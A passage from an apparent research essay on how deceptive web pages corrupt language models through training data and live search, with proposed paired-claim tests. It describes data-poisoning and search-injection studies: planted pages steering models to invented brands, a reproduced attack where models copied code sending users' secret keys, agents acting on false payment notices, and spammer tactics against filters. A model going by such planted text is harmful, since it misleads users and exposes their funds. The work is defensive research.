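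Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found no such effect from apparent authority. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on machine-written documents supporting a false claim. It made no difference whether the documents referred to famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because each tag in the earlier experiment had a record of being right or wrong, while Slocum and colleagues changed only how credible the documents looked. A site's address is more like a tag, because the model can encounter it on many pages.

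In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labeling training text improved performance on long prompts but could reduce it on short ones, because the models became worse at working out the kind of text from a few words. This matters for chatbots because people often ask them short questions.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged potentially harmful passages and steered the finished model away from wording likely to lead to the tag. They also had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the danger. These methods, together with filtering and examples of refusals, cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, though the model also refused more harmless requests. A developer could rewrite a false health advertisement in the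 same way, but would first have to know that it was false.

Nobody seems to have tested whether source labels in pretraining protect a model from deceptive sites. An experimenter could add the same false claims to pages from reliable and unreliable sites, then train one model with site names and one without. For now, developers can reasonably keep doubtful pages if they label the source, but labels don't justify keeping obvious spam.

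### What filtering can lose

Filters can do the most damage where text is scarce. Suppose a topic in a small language has 50 honest pages and 25 deceptive ones, and a filter removes 20 honest pages and 15 deceptive ones. The corruption rate falls from 33 to 25 per cent, but the model loses two-fifths of the honest text. Graf and colleagues note that small languages are also easier to flood with planted text. They may therefore need filtering more than English does, but credibility lists and trusted references probably cover them less well. Viewpoints that appear mainly on small, poorly linked sites face a similar risk.

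Credibility lists may also be politically biased. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that ratings of news sites from different sources agree closely. This suggests the raters aren't careless, but they could still share a political outlook. The misinformation labels in *CrediBench* come from two lists, one compiled by the Czech association Nelež. A model trained on such lists could extend their compilers' judgements to millions of sites that nobody has rated.

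A developer can check for bias by having people with different politics read a sample of the removed pages. The fair comparison is the share of each side's honest pages that the filter removes, since total removals could differ only because one side published more deception during the period.

Removing deceptive text also leaves a model with fewer examples to learn from when it comes to recognising deception. A model that has never seen a phishing message may be worse at warning a user about one. Maini and colleagues likewise argue that deleting harmful text discards useful information. Keeping articles that explain scams, along with a small labelled collection of real ones, should reduce this problem.

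### How spammers would adapt

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Open projects release their filters, so spammers can also test their text against them before publishing it. Graf and colleagues gained little by revising planted comments this way, but filters score the whole page, and someone who writes all of it has far more control over the score than someone who only adds a comment.

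Different thresholds for different subjects would give spammers a reason to disguise one subject as another. If the filter is strict on finance and lenient on games, a casino's owner can write about betting as if reviewing a video game. Developers should therefore check web addresses in every subject.

Scoring or labelling sites makes a good reputation more valuable to spammers, who could buy or hack respected sites, or publish accurate articles for a year before adding false ones. Comparing snapshots of a site might reveal a sudden change, but not a gradual one.

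A stricter filter may not cost a spammer much when writing is nearly free. Suppose a spammer wants 250 pages in a corpus, each page costs one cent, and one in 20 survives the filter. The spammer needs 5,000 pages, which cost $50. If only one in 200 survives, the cost rises to $500. Limiting the number of pages from each unfamiliar site could be more effective. If the developer considers only 20 pages per site, the 5,000 pages needed under the original filter require 250 sites, which cost $2,500 at $10 each. But the limit would also exclude text from small, honest sites, and spammers could avoid it by using hacked sites.

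## Testing models by subject area

Some deceptive text will get through any filter, and an overall test score is a poor way to tell whether it has changed a model. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions in a medical test are about commercial products, and deceptive text raises the model's error rate on those 20 from 5 to 25 per cent. The model gets four more questions wrong, so its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. Two versions of an uncorrupted model could easily differ by that much. This is probably why standard medical benchmarks missed the vaccine poisoning.

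Testing a model on only those 20 questions wouldn't show whether deception caused its mistakes, because models also make mistakes about obscure products that nobody has lied about. The tester needs to know how many mistakes to expect without deception.

### Paired claims and the direction of errors

Testers can pair each false claim that somebody profits from with a similar one that nobody profits from. For example, they could pair a claim about how much a branded berry extract lowers blood sugar with the same claim about a wild berry that nobody sells. The two should be about equally common in the training text, because models recall common facts better than rare ones.

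Ideally the tester would match the number of honest pages. If the extract and the wild berry each have 200 pages, but the seller wrote 150 of the extract's pages, the model has also had far less honest text about the extract to learn from. When the model's own corpus is private, the tester can get rough counts from an index of an open corpus.

The questions should also allow mistakes in both directions. "Does the extract cure diabetes?" has only one wrong answer, so ignorance and deception would produce the same error. "How much does the extract lower blood sugar?" lets the model guess too high or too low. Ignorance should produce both kinds of error, whereas a seller's pages should push answers upwards.

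Ignorance may not be perfectly balanced, since a model might overrate every remedy, including those that nobody sells. The paired claims make it possible to subtract this tendency:

excess error = (errors in the deceiver's direction − errors in the opposite direction) for profitable claims − the same difference for unprofitable claims

The figures in this example are invented. For the unprofitable claims, the deceiver's direction is the one a hypothetical seller would favour.

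| Claims | Errors in the deceiver's direction | Errors in the opposite direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody profits | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| Nobody profits | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

The excess is 3 points. A plain count of errors would also give a 3-point gap, 11 per cent against 8. But if the model had overrated 5 per cent of the profitable products and underrated 6 per cent, the plain count would be the same and the excess would be −3 points. That model would err towards underrating profitable products, which is the opposite of what a seller wants.

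The test should also include some true claims, to catch models that distrust everything. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) did something similar with AI agents. They wrote 196 false notices, such as demands for payment, and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. A warning cut the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29 to 7 per cent, but also cut the share of legitimate requests it carried out from 89 to 48 per cent.

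### Choosing claims and wording questions

Records of spam, scams and propaganda are the obvious source of profitable claims to test. The tester should choose the claims before trying any model. Scam2Prompt instead used requests that earlier models had failed for its final test.

Most entries in such records turn out to be unusable. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with 24,037 malicious addresses from three security databases. Automatic checks cut these to 791, and manual checks cut them to 325. The researchers needed sites that were still online, so a tester interested in training data could keep more addresses by using archived copies. For political claims, *SWARM* (2026) provides 2,183 search results in nine languages. People labelled each result by whether it supported one of twenty pro-Kremlin narratives. Like an audit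 based on blocklists, a test based on public records could miss deception that nobody has recorded.

The questions should resemble those ordinary users ask and shouldn't contain a scammer's address. Luo and colleagues tested chatbots with lists of five keywords and then with natural questions built from the same keywords. With natural questions, the share of ChatGPT Search's answers that cited a malicious site fell from 21 to 9 per cent, but the share for the Chinese chatbot Kimi rose from 36 to 46 per cent. These figures include answers that cited the site with a warning.

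Questions also should not hint that honesty is being tested. In most of their experiments, Kanaan and colleagues asked models to rate a notice's credibility before letting them act on it. When they left out the rating, the models acted on false notices 15 percentage points more often, on average. Asking "Is this source trustworthy?" first will therefore probably make a model look safer than it is in normal use.

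### Separating training from live search

The tester should test the same claims on the base model, the released chatbot with web search off, and the chatbot with search on. Base models don't reliably answer questions, but a tester can compare the probabilities they give to true and false versions of a sentence, as Graf and colleagues did with rival companies. The pattern of excess error across the three suggests where the problem began.

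| Base model | Chatbot, search off | Chatbot, search on | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Excess | Excess | Pretraining text |
| Excess | Excess | None | Pretraining text, corrected by search results |
| Excess | None | None | Pretraining text, masked by later training |
| None | Excess | Excess | Text used in later training |
| None | None | Excess | Live search |

Without a base model, a tester can still distinguish training from search, but not pretraining from later training.

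Live search can make a model with clean training data look badly corrupted. For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten search results for each of 225 products, replaced the main brand in some of them with an invented one, and asked 12 models for recommendations. The models named the invented brand in 5 of 1,680 answers (0.3 per cent) without search results, and in none of 275 answers with the unaltered results. When the top result was altered, some models recommended the invented brand 27 per cent of the time. When the top three were altered, the rate ranged from 13 to 74 per cent across models. Because the researchers made up the brands, the models could not have learned to recommend them from training data.

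Luo and colleagues used the same method to closely reproduce the Pump.fun theft. They invented a cryptocurrency platform and published instructions telling programmers to send it their secret keys. All eight models they tried on the AI search service Perplexity copied the harmful code and told users where to insert a key. The paper attributes the Pump.fun loss itself to ChatGPT's search feature. If that is right, the best-known financial case is not evidence of corrupted training data.

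In the main test, a malicious site appeared in 337 of 700 responses to keyword lists, although in 100 of the 337 it appeared only in the list of sources. The test wasn't repeated with search off, so the results don't show what the models had learned in training.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested models' live web search. They published one page about each of 56 invented claims and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The page or its content appeared in 31 per cent of 504 answers. The rate was 56 per cent for pages on a long-established site and zero for pages on new sites that the team hadn't submitted to Google.

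The rate didn't differ significantly between health, business, politics, law and technology. With only about 11 claims per subject, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But it suggests that once someone has planted a page on a topic with no other pages, the page's visibility matters more than its subject. The payoff from deception may still affect how many pages people plant in each subject.

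A chatbot may have searched the web even when it cites no sources. In five answers, Gemini used content from a planted page without citing it. The tester should switch off the search tool through the developer's interface rather than ask the chatbot not to search. With search on, saved results like Luo and Chen's allow a fair comparison between models, while live results show what users would encounter that day.

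### Languages and training dates

Repeating the test in several languages can help trace an error to its source. If a seller has advertised a remedy only in Polish, the excess should be larger in Polish than in English, although models transfer some knowledge between languages.

The evidence is even stronger if the excess appears only in versions trained after the false pages went online, which makes those pages a likely cause. Newer versions differ in many other ways, but most of those differences should affect the unprofitable claims too.

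Testers can also make use of the dates when corrections were published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them. A tester could make the same comparison with search off to find out whether a correction in the training data outweighs the original falsehood.

### How many claims a test needs

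Suppose the tester wants to distinguish an error rate of 5 per cent on unprofitable claims from 8 per cent on profitable ones. The number of claims needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 claims per group.

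That is enough to compare errors in the deceiver's direction. Subtracting errors in the opposite direction adds random variation, so detecting the 3-point excess in the earlier example would take about 1,630 claims per group. Large effects need far fewer claims, such as about 140 per group to distinguish 5 from 15 per cent. Testing all 24 WebOrganizer topics for the smaller difference would take over 50,000 claims, so it makes sense to start with a few subjects with very different predicted results.

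Asking about the same claim repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Kamińska and Klynina asked the models each of their questions about Kremlin narratives five times with randomness turned off, and got the same probabilities every time. Different wordings provide some new information, but less than different claims do. Guerra and colleagues estimated that 37 per cent of the variation left after accounting for factors such as visibility came from differences between claims. If answers to different wordings of a claim have a correlation of 0.37, using five wordings per claim multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + 4 × 0.37, or about 2.5. The tester would then need about 2,600 questions on 520 claims to get as much information as from one question on each of 1,055 claims. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate comes from a different kind of test and a statistical model that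 doesn't measure variation in percentage points.

Each subject should be tested with many claims because results can vary widely from one claim to another. When Kamińska and Klynina asked four models in Russian about the annexation of Crimea, all four gave the documented position a probability of 75 per cent. On whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", the probability ranged from 30 to 95 per cent.

### Health, finance and political tests in 2026

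OpenAI's HealthBench is a widely used health test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes 5,000 scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The test measures the general quality of medical advice, so a model could score well while repeating a few sellers' claims. Models have little room to improve on the part whose grading criteria at least two physicians had validated. According to a chart from OpenAI, seven older models scored between 83 and 93 per cent on that part and between 0 and 32 per cent on the hardest scenarios.

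Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor, HealthBench Professional, in which about a third of the examples come from physicians trying to make models fail. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than specialists who had web access and unlimited time. But a physician looking for a model's weaknesses may not ask about the claims sellers promote.

The *BMJ Open* audit described earlier comes closer to testing such claims. But according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, it had only ten questions per topic, which is far too few to compare topics.

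The clearest health test involving sellers with a motive to mislead is about stem cells. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes 540 queries to six chatbots about treating Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4 per cent led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53 per cent for Meta's Llama, 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 0.8 per cent for Grok. About a sixth of the commercial links led to clinics that sell a behavioural therapy for autism, which the researchers hadn't asked about. They believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in more searches. However, the study counted links, so like the political audits it mostly measures live search, and a clinic's page may be accurate even if the clinic sells treatments.

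In finance, *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models on 12 investment scenarios, some of them fraudulent, in 3,360 conversations. The models warned about fraud more consistently than ordinary people did, even when the user was already keen to invest. This is reassuring for cases where a user describes the fraud, but it doesn't show whether a model would recommend a fraudulent broker unprompted. Twelve scenarios is also a small sample, despite the number of conversations. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) covers financial crimes such as market manipulation and bribery, but it seems to test whether models will help a wrongdoer rather than whether a wrongdoer has misled them.

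Other tests also include the false claim in the question. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which chatbots often failed to recognise false health claims written in confident medical language. Kanaan and colleagues had three models rate the credibility of false claims and genuine news on a seven-point scale. The genuine news scored 1.9 to 2.5 points higher in every subject, including finance, health and elections. These similar gaps are weak evidence about corruption by subject, because the items were newer than the models' training data.

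For politics, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no chatbot repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, though some gave outdated answers. Even if all 22 questions had concerned false claims, a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate as high as 13 per cent on similar questions. Kamińska and Klynina's test is closer to the paired design because it measures whether answers lean towards the Kremlin's position, but it covers only ten disputes.

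| Test | Are there motivated deceivers behind the claims? | Does it separate training from search? | Is there room for improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Not its focus | No | Little on the validated part |
| HealthBench Professional | Not its focus | No | Unclear, but the best system beats physicians |
| *BMJ Open* audit | Behind many | No | Yes, on 2025 results |
| Stem-cell study | Yes | No | Yes, for most of the chatbots |
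| Powdthavee | Yes, in the fraudulent scenarios | Not relevant, as the user describes the offer | Unclear, but models beat ordinary people |
| Full Fact's daily questions | Behind some | No | Little on repeating misinformation |
| Kamińska and Klynina | Yes | Yes, as it tests open models without search | Yes |

None of these tests seems to compare profitable claims with matched unprofitable ones. Without that comparison, a poor result in health or finance could be caused by difficult questions as easily as by deceptive training data.

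### From test results to better filters

If excess errors appear with search off, the developer can look up the claims in the corpus, read the pages that support them and find out which filters let those pages through. If the excess appears only with search on, changing the training data won't help, and the developer should look at how the chatbot chooses its sources.

The developer should hide some of the claims from whoever adjusts the filters. Otherwise a filter may remove pages about the tested supplements and leave similar pages about other supplements. After changing the filter, the developer can train a small model on the new corpus and test it on the hidden claims.

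The same test could check filters that developers already use. Bergmanis and colleagues removed websites linked to Russian state media from their training data in every language. The Russian pages that remain may still be one-sided on topics where the law silences critics, such as the war. Questions in Russian about those topics, paired with questions about disputes in which the state takes no side, would show whether removing the websites was enough.

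### Scoring the predictor in advance

Test results can also show whether the net-payoff estimate predicts anything, as long as its supporters publish their ranking of subjects first. A rank correlation then measures how well the predicted order matches the measured one. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of subjects. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. These rankings are invented.

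| Subject | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfeit goods | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Mortgages | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Celebrity news | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Glaciers | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. With only six subjects, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. A correlation of about 0.41 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if there were 24 subjects.

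Measurement error makes even a good predictor look worse than it is. With 1,055 claims per group, the standard error of a 3-point difference is about 1.1 points. If the true differences between subjects have a standard deviation of 1 point, a perfect predictor's correlation with the measured differences would average only about 0.7.

The net-payoff estimate should also have to beat simpler predictors, such as ad prices or the amount of honest text on a subject. Luo and Chen's results suggest that the amount of honest text could be a strong predictor. They asked six models to recommend brands without any search results and measured how often the models named the same brands. Models tended to recommend the fake brand less often in product categories where they agreed more (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). On average, they recommended it in 23 per cent of cases for phones and computers,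 where a few famous brands dominate, and in 82 per cent for restaurants.

This isn't evidence against the payoff hypothesis, because Luo and Chen polluted the same number of pages in every category. On the real web, payoff should affect how many deceptive pages people publish, while the model's existing knowledge affects how much damage each page does. A subject could therefore have a very corrupted corpus and few model errors, or the reverse. If the corpus is open, the fairest test of the hypothesis is to compare the predicted ranking with corruption rates from a page audit. A separate test can then measure how well those rates predict the model's errors.
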